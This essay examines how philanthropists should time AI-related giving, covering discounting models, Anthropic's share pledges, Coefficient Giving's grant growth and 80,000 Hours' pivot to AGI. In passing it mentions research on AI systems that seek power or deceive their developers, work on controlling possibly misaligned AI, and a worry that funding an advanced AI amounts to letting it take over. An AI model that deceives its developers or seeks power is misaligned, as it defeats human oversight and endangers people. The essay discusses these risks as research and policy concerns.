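Suppose the money grows by 5% a year for ten years, with a 1% chance each year that someone loses it or spends it on something else. Growth multiplies it by 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63, and the chance that it survives is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90. If later opportunities are as good as today's, waiting multiplies the gift's expected value by 1.47, before counting the risk that AI makes it useless. Waiting is therefore worse than giving now if that risk exceeds 1 − 1/1.47, or about 32%.

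In the opening section's hypothetical forecast, the chance of AI within ten years is about 60%. Toby Ord thinks it is a little under 50%. A donor who accepts either forecast and thinks the gift would be useless after AI arrives should give now. The experts on the LEAP panel, who see roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, could reasonably wait.

A higher return makes a large difference.

| Growth over ten years | After a 1% yearly chance of loss | Waiting fails if the chance of being too late exceeds |
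|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1.47 | 32% |
| 7% a year | 1.78 | 44% |
| 20% a year | 5.6 | 82% |
| Tenfold | 9.0 | 89% |
| Hundredfold | 90 | 99% |

The last two rows span the returns that Forethought researchers MacAskill and Tom Davidson consider plausible for donors who take transformative AI seriously. They discuss these returns in the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, which is about the period when AI would rapidly improve AI. They think the market has not priced in these returns.

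But multiplying the four factors is valid only if they are independent, and for AI shares they aren't. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI arrives within ten years, the shares grow tenfold if it does and by half if it doesn't, and money is useless once AI has arrived. Only the growth without AI then counts, so the true figure is 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6, and the donor should give now. Multiplying the average growth of 6.6 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1.5) by the 40% chance of not being too late gives 2.6, which wrongly favours waiting because it includes gains the donor can't use.

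If money spent after AI arrives keeps even a tenth of its usefulness, the tenfold gain adds 0.6 × 10 × 0.1, or another 0.6. That brings the total to 1.2, so waiting is better than giving now. Including the yearly chance of loss would lower the total to about 1.1. So someone who holds AI shares needs to know both when AI will arrive and how useful money will be afterward.

### Cook and Corlouer's model of 2022

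The test compares two dates, but a large funder can spend a little every year. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) calculated a spending schedule for an imaginary funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk, then about $4 billion. Each year the funder divides it between research, influence over AI developers and governments, and savings. Savings grow by 20% a year at first, and this rate falls to 8.5% over ten years, because Cook and Corlouer expected new donors to keep joining. Each extra dollar spent in a year achieves less than the one before, and influence becomes more expensive as others start competing for it.

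Research and influence together make up "preparedness". The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

the sum, over all years, of (chance that AGI arrives in that year) × (chance that it goes well, given the preparedness reached by then).

The second term follows an S-shaped curve, as in the logistic model described earlier, so extra preparation helps most in the steep middle part. A funder with little money may therefore do best to save until it can afford to reach that part, while a rich funder should spend enough to reach it now.

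| Average share of the fund to spend each year, 2022–2030 | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AGI safe is easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

These figures are approximate, and Cook and Corlouer give values from 5% to 9% for the last cell in different places. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year, which was too little in every case. When safety is hard, a funder has to spend fast to have any chance if AGI is near, but has a reason to save if AGI is far off.

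With ten times as much money, which new AI wealth could provide, the model's measure of success rises from 0.32 to 0.67, and the best plan is to spend a larger share of the fund each year. Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a clear sign that AGI is close, after which the funder spends 10% of its money within six months. This raised the measure of success by 36% and, surprisingly, made it better to spend more before the alarm too.

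Two months later, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated the value of getting the date right. A funder who goes from being almost certain of medium timelines to almost certain of short ones gains 40% by changing plan, while one who moves in the other direction gains only 20%. Under Cook's assumptions, planning for too late a date is the worse mistake.

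The forecast of steady growth failed the next month, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind the FTX Foundation collapsed. Cook and Corlouer had named the foundation as one of the main funders. Charities that had relied on its grants faced demands to return them. The collapse shows why the test needs a factor for lost money.

A more lasting limitation is that the model counts only what money does before AGI arrives. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* relaxes this assumption by giving some value to money left afterwards. It still finds that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but the best plan spends a smaller share each decade. Neither model includes AI that could do the charities' research for them.

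### Anthropic's pledges

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and staff had already promised much of their stake to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out where the money would come from and when it could move. The table values everything at the offer price.

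| Source | Value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $70 billion | No timetable announced |
| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's matching gifts | about $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| 80% of the seven founders' shares | $112 billion | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The total of about $250 billion moves with the share price. It was roughly $290 billion when the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, and $262 billion two trading days later, when they closed at $87.64. The board can also add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value.

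Waiting has paid well so far. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion, so the sum they could give roughly tripled in eight months. Employees seem to expect further gains, since would-be buyers were reportedly struggling to find any willing to sell their shares.

The founders' pledge is the largest and least certain part. Anthropic's filing describes such promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. If *AI 2027* is right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, some of the founders' shares may become available only after then.

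Not all of this money should be counted as longtermist. Anthropic co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei have distanced themselves from effective altruism, and the company has suggested using its fund to help with AI's effects on jobs. OpenAI's foundation is a second large source of money. Its 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

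### How much will donors give each year?

Most estimates start from a May 2026 essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff expected $370 billion in new charitable assets, and spending 10% of that each year would provide $37 billion (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The Center for Global Development, a poverty research institute, expects $50–100 billion a year (*Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, 2026). Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so an extra $40 billion would raise the national total by less than a tenth.

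The assumed rate of spending matters more than the share price. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion from July 2026, political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1–1.5% a year. The table applies several rates to $400 billion, the rough total that Alexander Berger, head of Coefficient Giving, used in the same discussion.

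| Share spent each year | Where the rate comes from | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1.5% | Usual giving by the wealthy, according to Reich | $4–6 billion |
| 5% | The payout rule for private foundations | $20 billion |
| 10% | Ransohoff's assumption | $40 billion |
| 15–20% | Reported average for donor-advised funds | $60–80 billion |

A donor-advised fund gives donors an immediate tax benefit and lets them recommend grants later. Berger is fairly relaxed about these funds because their average payout is high. Reich calls them a scandal because donors are never obliged to pay anything out, and a high average can include accounts that sit untouched for a lifetime. If Anthropic's staff put their shares into such funds, they could honour every pledge and still have given nothing to a working charity by the time AGI arrives.

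Reich also thinks their beliefs should make them unusually quick to give, which he described as a matter of whether they have "the courage of their convictions". If AI brings abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes may need charity afterward, and the years before it are when donors can help avoid a catastrophe.

### Can charities use the money?

"The challenge is that deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy told the Associated Press in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, spent months finding out what would stop it from growing quickly. One obstacle was phones, which it supplies for about $15 each, so it has built a supply chain for many more.

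For global poverty, these limits look manageable. The Center for Global Development argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively, and its suggestions include vaccines for the poorest countries. Berger notes that $40 billion a year is about the size of the 2025 American cuts to foreign aid, so donors could at least replace the lost aid. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that the 1.8 million existing American non-profits can absorb the money without new infrastructure.

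AI safety is a much smaller field. In the podcast with Davidson, MacAskill estimated that the good opportunities available now could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some of the most useful organisations can't freely take Anthropic money. METR, whose report on Anthropic did much to change forecasts, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives so that it can judge the companies impartially. Gifts from other donors are therefore harder to replace at these organisations.

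Carol N (2026) argues in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that MacAskill's figure is far too low, because Americans would spend $20 billion on the 2026 election alone and having wise leaders in office when AI takes off could be extremely valuable. The election spending shows that a donor can spend billions, but not that the last billion would do much good, since large sums from AI donors might provoke a backlash against the candidates they support.

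### Saving money to buy AI labour

MacAskill used to favour patient giving because later generations would know more. His newer argument, developed with Davidson and then with Mia Taylor, is about the next few years, and holds that donors don't have to spend their money before AGI arrives. In Forethought's October 2026 podcast *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, MacAskill and Taylor discuss why spending charitable money on AI labour during the intelligence explosion could be valuable.

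An invented example shows why this could be powerful. Suppose a year of a researcher's work costs a charity $250,000 today, and AI can later do the same work for $1,000. If the charity's investments have meanwhile grown tenfold, the original sum would buy 2,500 times as much research, and the charity would avoid spending months finding the right person. MacAskill and Davidson suggest using AI researchers to work on defences against biological attack, information security and the inner workings of AI, as well as neglected subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics. They also expect donors who adapt to the new prices faster than large institutions to find bargains.

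MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give only 5% of their charitable budget before the end of 2029. Carol N, who had read the draft, thought it should be 30–50%. Spread over the period from August 2026, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year and hers is 9–15%. Both are lower than the 25–35% a year that Cook and Corlouer recommended to funders with a median AI timeline of 2030.

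Her main objection was that everyone else's money will grow too. Suppose a donor can give $1 billion this year and supply half of all the funding, or wait for the money to grow tenfold. By then, donors with AI shares who had been waiting to give $100 billion a year will have $1 trillion a year to give, and the donor's $10 billion will be about 1% of the total. If a gift's impact depends on its share of total funding, the gift will have one-fiftieth of the impact it would have had this year. The tenfold return doesn't change this result, because it multiplies the other donors' money too.

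Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio, an organisation working on biological threats, had made a similar point about Anthropic's share sale in December 2025. If the charities you support will receive much more money next year, your own dollars do more good now. But Carol N's example assumes that every new donor funds the same causes. If only a tenth of the new money went to those causes, the share would fall from 50% to about 10%, and waiting would be five times worse instead of fifty. A large enough fall in the price of research could make up for that.

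Other objections concern what money can do once AI is that capable. Carol N said that giving an advanced AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment would be like letting it take over. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom a commenter quoted, called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argued that by the time the money is spent, we will be dead, have already lost, or be winning and have plenty of money.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different goals. Money saved until after a takeover can't prevent it, so donors who mainly fear takeover need to spend much of theirs earlier. MacAskill thinks there is more to gain by improving the future that follows survival, as his estimates in the previous section showed. If AI researchers could help with that during the intelligence explosion, it makes sense to save money for that period, even at a substantial risk that it never gets used.

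MacAskill also has doubts about waiting. Scaling up charity may depend on learning from real projects one after another, and AI research can't shorten a two-year trial. New organisations need time to earn trust, and one commenter on Carol N's reply pointed out that growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions, or building pilot factories, can't be left until the last moment. Donors may also lose interest while they wait. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that donors irrevocably hand their money to independent foundations bound by a constitution. This would keep the money committed if donors lost interest, but it would also prevent them from changing their plans for good reasons.

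They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because someone with $10,000 can still find an excellent project that needs the money today. For large donors, MacAskill accepts that the best gifts now are often those that make it possible to give more, and faster, at the crucial time. Carol N replied that ordinary giving already does much of this, because it starts organisations and gives donors practice.

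## How Coefficient Giving divides its grants between early and late AI

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, expects to commit more than $1 billion to the field in 2026, about six times as much as in 2024. It is spending faster partly because its leaders now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. One of its teams plans for AI arriving that soon, while the others plan for a wider range of dates.

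Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. Besides AI work, it funds global health, animal welfare and scientific research, so it has to divide its money between causes as well as between early and late AI.

### Why it doesn't back a single outlook

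Coefficient Giving calls its method worldview diversification, which means putting substantial money behind each of several worldviews. A worldview here is a set of beliefs about what matters morally and how a donor can bring about change. Coefficient's *Worldview Diversification* lists four, centred on measurable gains in wellbeing (often for the world's poorest people), preventing global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and extending moral concern to animals.

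*Worldview Diversification* (2016), by Coefficient co-founder Holden Karnofsky, defends splitting money between worldviews by arguing that returns diminish as more money goes to each one. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Without diminishing returns, a donor who wants to do the most good would have reason to give everything to the worldview with the highest expected value. Investors diversify because they fear ruin, but Coefficient accepts that this reason doesn't apply to a philanthropist, whose failed bet merely does no good.

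Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Suppose also that spending the whole budget on one worldview does only twice as much good as spending a tenth of it. Putting everything into the best worldview then yields 2 × 5 = 10 units, while spreading the budget evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14. If the best worldview is k times as good as each of the others, concentrating yields 2k and spreading yields k + 9, so concentrating does more good when k is above 9.

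Many longtermists would put k far above 9, because they count the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Karnofsky conceded that the argument fails if one worldview is orders of magnitude better than the others. He also noted that some people would bet on the far future even if the case for it had a 99% chance of being wrong. But he was unsure about the expected-value method, and on balance he thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable.

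His other argument was about fairness. If people with different values made an agreement before knowing which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would spend some of it on the others' causes. On Karnofsky's figures, a rich person who kept only a tenth for their own cause would lose half the good they could have done for it, while everyone else's causes would gain a great deal. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) suggested dividing the money into "buckets" sized by how credible each worldview is, how much is at stake if it is right, and what such agreements would require.

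Coefficient now relies most on the claim that worldviews have no common scale. Someone who thinks a hen's suffering matters and someone who thinks it doesn't will rank causes differently even if they share the same evidence. The claim is persuasive for animals, but less so for AI and global health, because an AI catastrophe would kill many of the people malaria charities save. Coefficient's practice also doesn't fully fit the claim. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that staff have tried to make an extra dollar do equal good within causes and sometimes across them, which requires some common scale.

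The moral arguments for splitting money don't apply to early and late AI at all, because the arrival date is a question of fact. Diminishing returns do apply. If Karnofsky's guess holds at every level of spending, good done grows with money to the power of 0.30, since 10^0.30 is about 2. A funder gets the most from its budget when the last dollar does equal good on both sides, which happens when

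early budget / late budget = (value of early work / value of late work)^1.43,

where 1.43 is 1/(1 − 0.30) and the values compare equal sums, weighted by the probability of each case. A funder who thinks early work is twice as valuable should give it 73% of the money, and one who thinks it is ten times as valuable should still keep 4% for late AI. Coefficient has published no such calculation, but this one gives a reason to hedge that doesn't depend on any theory of moral uncertainty.

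### How beliefs about AI became grants

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Around 2019 the organisation set up a "worldview investigations" team to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes, especially beliefs about AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who came to lead the team, recounts this history in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) and recalls the team's hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad".

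How soon AI arrives determines which of a funder's projects have time to finish. Cotra studied this question in her biological anchors report, and Carlsmith did so by estimating how much computation a human brain performs. How fast AI then improves determines how much warning people get, and Tom Davidson modelled that speed from trends in computing power. To gauge how big AI's effects would be, Davidson also studied whether it could cause explosive economic growth. Carlsmith investigated the last hypothesis, that AI would be bad, in reports on AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers.

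The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful outsider who didn't trust the staff could follow it and point out mistakes. It took GiveWell's public analyses of malaria nets as its model. But the organisation's AI grants began about four years before the team did, so the reports mostly refined a view it already held. Cotra's estimate of a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was close to the guess Karnofsky had made in 2016 for the same date. Staff never agreed on a single date. In its list of their writings on AI, Open Philanthropy stressed that it had no institutional view and that staff and grantees often disagreed.

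Grants did not rise steadily as the evidence for early AI grew. In 2024 the organisation gave only about $46 million to technical AI safety research. Berger admitted in Open Philanthropy's review of that year that it had increased this spending too slowly. He attributed this to difficulty finding senior staff, disappointing results from earlier technical grants, and the organisation's slowness to see that more capable AI made safety experiments more useful. Cotra had managed these grants until 2024, then moved to tracking AI progress and planning for transformative AI arriving within a few years. A search for an experienced outside successor failed.

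In 2025 a new team published a list of research it wanted to fund, simplified its approvals, and more than tripled technical safety grants to $157 million. The governance team separately gave over $140 million. Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, reported the wider totals around September 2026 in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
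| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

Coefficient's giving to all causes rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, so AI's share went from about a quarter to about a third. If everything outside AI and biosecurity also grows by half in 2026, AI will take about half of the total. (These shares are too low if Oehlsen's AI figures leave out some governance grants.)

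The growth in AI grants has not required cuts in global health. Coefficient directed $87 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2024 and allocated $175 million for 2026, and Oehlsen expects giving to global health and farm animals to grow significantly this year. An outside tally, *Historical EA funding data* (2025), found signs that AI was taking funding from global health, but its author later added data that changed some of the conclusions. The split in funding between people and animals is harder to follow. A commenter on *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) complained that Berger discussed the balance between catastrophic risks and everything else but not between humans and animals.

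Spending on AI is now far above the level at which Karnofsky expected returns to fall off. In 2016 he thought tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause like this for the next decade or so. By his rule for diminishing returns, raising spending from $50 million to $1 billion would do only about two and a half times as much good. Coefficient's leaders evidently think the rule no longer fits, because researchers can now run experiments on powerful models and spend large sums on computing power, and because many more people can do the work.

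Longtermism explains little of the increase. When Berger took over from Karnofsky in 2023, a reader worried that giving to longtermist causes would fall. Moskovitz replied that he thought they were "underfunding x-risk even without longtermism math", partly because he had come to expect AI sooner and partly because the FTX money was no longer available.

Beliefs about AI timelines have also begun to change grants outside the catastrophe budget. Coefficient expected to allocate $10–30 million to projects that help people in poorer countries benefit from advanced AI and avoid its harms, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The call covered research, policy work and field-building, but excluded new AI tools for particular health problems. So even under the worldview that prefers measurable results, Coefficient now makes some grants that depend on AI's arrival.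 In biosecurity, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* gives viruses engineered with AI tools as one reason for spending more.

### A team for the next few years

Berger warned in his March 2026 letter that AI grants might not rise dramatically that year, because staff would spend much of their time creating organisations that could use funding in 2027 and 2028. About six months later, Oehlsen expected AI grants to nearly triple. In August alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025.

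Berger, who had worked mainly on global health, changed his views gradually. At first he doubted that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected progress to slow, and by 2026 he was struck by how much more accurate the people with short timelines had been. Oehlsen's timelines shortened because of rapid gains in AI's abilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and her daily use of AI. Neither predicted a specific year.

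Oehlsen's second reason for speed was the new money expected from shareholders in AI companies. Organisations need time to hire and make plans, so she argued that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years". This would be a reason to build up the field now even if AI were 15 years away, so the growth in spending overstates how much Coefficient is relying on AI arriving early. Oehlsen thinks most of the work is worth doing on long timelines too.

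Coefficient Giving's clearest bet on early AI is a team called Short Timelines Special Projects, which Claire Zabel started in 2025. Its task, according to the job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, is to make sure that money does whatever good it can if AI arrives soon. The team looks for useful projects that no other team covers well enough. It makes grants, does its own research, recruits founders, brings senior people together and considers working with for-profit companies. Zabel ran the team that builds up the field, which is typically slow work, from 2018 to 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's profile of her.

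Coefficient's other AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across possible arrival dates for AI. The governance team, for example, was looking for a China specialist to support Chinese work on AI safety. This work is slow, as MacAskill and Taylor noted, so a funder certain that AI would arrive in 2027 would have little reason to start it. Oehlsen gives no budget for Zabel's team, so outsiders can't tell what percentage of the money is for early AI. Even a budget would be an imperfect guide, because much of what the team does isn't grantmaking and much of what the other teams fund would help if AI came early.

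Several large grants from 2026 show both urgency and hedging.

| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new organisation under Geoffrey Irving for rigorous alignment research |
| Redwood Research | over $70 million for two years | Expanding research, including on how to control AI that may be misaligned |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Tracking AI progress and studying its economic effects |
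| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million to begin with | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

Resolution's grant is Coefficient's largest ever for AI safety. Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, got approval 12 days after first speaking to Coefficient. Epoch's grant is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years. Coefficient's AI timelines are more evident in the speed and size of these grants than in its choice of projects. An institute that draws mathematicians into a new field would probably do more good with ten years than with two, and Epoch's funding lasts well past when the most aggressive forecasters expect automated research.

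### When staff time is the limit

Oehlsen says Coefficient is limited more by staff time than by money. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, estimated in May that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year (Muehlhauser 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). If Coefficient hires one person fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year, as it would under patient philanthropy, though nobody chose to wait.

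Coefficient has responded by shortening its investigations and giving the people who know each project more say in decisions. A typical grant now needs only one approval besides the investigator's. Staff encourage the best grantees to ask for more money, including for computing power and higher salaries. More than half of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026.

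Coefficient has also begun to create organisations instead of waiting for applications. Muehlhauser wrote that as his team's timelines shortened, it put more effort into identifying gaps and finding founders to fill them. The gaps he listed included a credible scorecard for AI companies, more outside auditors, and ways to verify international agreements on AI. The team closed an open call for proposals to make time for this work. Coefficient has also advertised for recruiters to headhunt founders (*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*) and started Project Tailwind, a programme for people with ambitious ideas, especially staff at AI companies.

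Coefficient wants to start new organisations because time is short, but they can take years to grow. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers and Coefficient's favourite success. MATS began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and now trains around 100 people at a time. An organisation founded in the autumn of 2026 will not have seven years to grow if the *AI 2027* team is right. Muehlhauser says nobody had sent good applications for some of the most important work, so giving existing groups more money would not have filled the gaps. Giving an experienced founder $160 million from the outset is one way to speed up growth, although money cannot buy all the trust and practice that a young organisation lacks.

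### What critics say

Much of the criticism is about the field's dependence on one funder. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory of donors, lists about $550 million in AI safety grants for 2025, of which Coefficient gave $400 million, or just over 70%. This outside estimate is somewhat higher than Oehlsen's figure. The directory forecasts that Coefficient's share will fall to about 56% in 2026, because Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give hundreds of millions of dollars. But Coefficient has more influence than its share suggests, because it also advises dozens of other AI safety donors.

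If Coefficient's staff misjudge when advanced AI will arrive or which kind of work is best, few other donors have enough money to compensate. For example, technical spending was low in 2024 partly because earlier grants had disappointed the staff. Leaders of effective-altruist organisations surveyed in 2023 also admitted that they deferred somewhat to Coefficient's priorities, so grantees' agreement with its staff is weak evidence that the staff are right.

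Some critics think Coefficient turns down or delays too much good work. A commenter on Muehlhauser's article said five groups, including METR, MATS and Apollo, could each use another $10 million. The commenter had helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to investigate proposals and then distributes millions of dollars. The commenter argued that Coefficient could copy this method if it works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

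Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser replied that a good group might still lack money because it wants other donors, because its extra projects are worthwhile but fall below Coefficient's standard, or because it is waiting for staff to review it. The first two are sensible reasons not to give more, but by giving the third, Muehlhauser concedes much of the criticism. A funder who thinks there may be only a few years left should accept more mistakes in order to move faster, and Coefficient has since moved in that direction by approving grants more quickly.

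Moving quickly also has drawbacks. One critic said Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and wanted a public account of what had gone wrong before the organisation hired even more of the field's talent. Oehlsen expects to keep refusing many good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones. One researcher wanted to make grants for enhancing human intelligence, which some people in AI safety consider an important second or third priority. The researcher asked whether it was worth applying for a job and got no reply. Enhancing human intelligence could help only if AI comes late, so a turn towards short timelines would crowd out this kind of work, although the lack of a reply may have had other causes.

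### Why Karnofsky and Carlsmith left

Expecting AI sooner has also led senior staff to leave. Karnofsky's first reason in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023) was that transformative AI might arrive within the decade. He thought this less than 50% likely but "too likely for my comfort". He wanted to work directly on AI safety, beginning with safety standards for AI companies. He had also always hoped to build several organisations instead of running one indefinitely.

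Holden Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for good in April 2024 to join the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He planned to study which AI abilities could make a global catastrophe more likely and how to detect them early, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. He later moved to Anthropic.

Carlsmith followed him there in November 2025 to help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Carlsmith gave no date for transformative AI. He thought this might be the best way he could help "right now", because the stakes were rising quickly as AI gained influence, and he wanted to see up close a process he had long studied from a distance. He was not sure he was right. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and similar companies are building will destroy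 humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He still judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and promised to leave if he decided joining was a mistake.

Several readers of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* objected to Carlsmith accepting shares in Anthropic. One argued that someone who helps decide how Claude should behave should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe to release. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but kept the shares for now, partly because he could give the money away and partly for personal reasons such as security and family. Another Anthropic employee had made a binding pledge to donate half of his shares. A reader urged such donors to hurry because "time is fast running out" and their wealth would be useless if the world ended before they spent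 it.

These moves leave Coefficient with less of the expertise it needs to judge AI timelines itself. Cotra and Davidson also left in 2025. Berger was glad that such research could continue at places like METR and Forethought, but thought that turning a good theoretical paper into a plan for spending money took much more work. He was considering rebuilding an AI research team in 2026 and raising pay, though not to match the AI companies, where some of the people Coefficient wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year.

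## Two organisations that changed course: 80,000 Hours and MIRI

Coefficient Giving can respond to shorter AI timelines by adding a team, because it has enough money to follow several plans at once, but smaller organisations have to choose. In March 2025 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation that Benjamin Todd co-founded, decided to put its new effort into AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already turned from research on controlling advanced AI to campaigning for an international halt to its development. Both think time is short and give similar dates, but they disagree about whether more people working on AI safety could succeed before superintelligence arrives.

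### What 80,000 Hours changed

80,000 Hours, named for the number of hours in an average career, is openly longtermist. In its current strategy, it counts improving the prospects of all future generations among the most morally important things anyone can do (80,000 Hours, 2026). It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the 2025 decision changed how much staff time went to AI, not its ranking.

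80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gave three reasons for the change. Staff thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. Few people had worked on the risks. And governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so there was still time to influence them.

| Programme | What changed | What stayed |
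|---|---|---|
| Advising | A higher bar for applicants, which cut calls by about 20%, and offers of calls to people who could soon help with AI safety | Advisers already favoured people interested in AI |
| Podcast | Far more on AGI, and new staff to release episodes faster | Old episodes |
| Job board | A higher bar for jobs outside AI, and more prominence for AI jobs | Listings in global health, climate change and animal welfare |
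| Articles | Almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI | Old articles, with less promotion, and the general career guide |

80,000 Hours staff now judge work by how much it helps make AI go better, not by how closely it relates to AI. Work on engineered pandemics still qualifies, because AI may make them easier to cause. Staff do little or no new research on careers in other fields.

The effect of AI timelines is easiest to see in 80,000 Hours' headhunting. The organisation stopped drawing up lists of candidates for employers in 2021, when early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. It started again in 2023, partly because early transformative AI seemed more likely and staff wanted programmes that produce results sooner. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported 491 searches by mid-2025 and 24 placements in which a search had made some difference, or about one placement for every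 twenty searches. A language model has since cut the human work on a search from several hours to as little as five minutes, though staff were unsure how good the automated lists were.

### Why "plausible" was enough

80,000 Hours never said that AGI by 2030 was likely. It called the date "far from guaranteed" and its own strategy a bet that might not pay off. Such a bet can be a good one at well below even odds. Suppose an article on AI careers does four times as much good as an article on another subject if AGI comes by 2030, and half as much if it comes later. (These numbers are invented.) If p is the chance of AGI by 2030, the AI article is the better choice when

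4p + 0.5(1 − p) > 1,

which is true for any p above one in seven. If early AGI only doubles the value of the article, p has to be above one in three.

The organisation may not have needed even that much. It already considered AI the top problem when its staff expected AGI much later, so it presumably thinks AI articles are worth writing whether AGI comes soon or much later. If so, the chance of AGI by 2030 mainly affects how fast it should work and how many other subjects it should drop. Staff said they didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that first.

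### Objections to the change

The most common complaint about 80,000 Hours' shift to AI was that it left a gap. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved in effective altruism, more than named anything else. One reader of the announcement wanted a sister organisation to take on the AI work, so that a lean version of 80,000 Hours could continue under its existing name. The reader argued that new projects could not quickly replace thirteen years of refinement and trust, and that if transformative AI is five years away, people who have spent their careers on nuclear risk need to be doing their best work now, whatever they think about AGI.

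A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that they had considered a separate website and might still build one. But they had to decide what to do with their existing staff and website, and the site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was. The announcement also pointed readers to other advisers, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

*The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, by a student who had used 80,000 Hours to move from clinical medicine to biosecurity, objected that nobody outside the organisation had any warning. The student thought they would probably never have joined the movement if the site had offered only AI. One commenter replied that the announcement only made official what the movement's institutions had been doing for years, which was steering people towards AI, and that open advocacy was easier for young people to judge. That answers the charge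 of concealment, but it doesn't help the next medical student who might have been good at biosecurity. Giving other advisers a few months' notice would have taken little effort.

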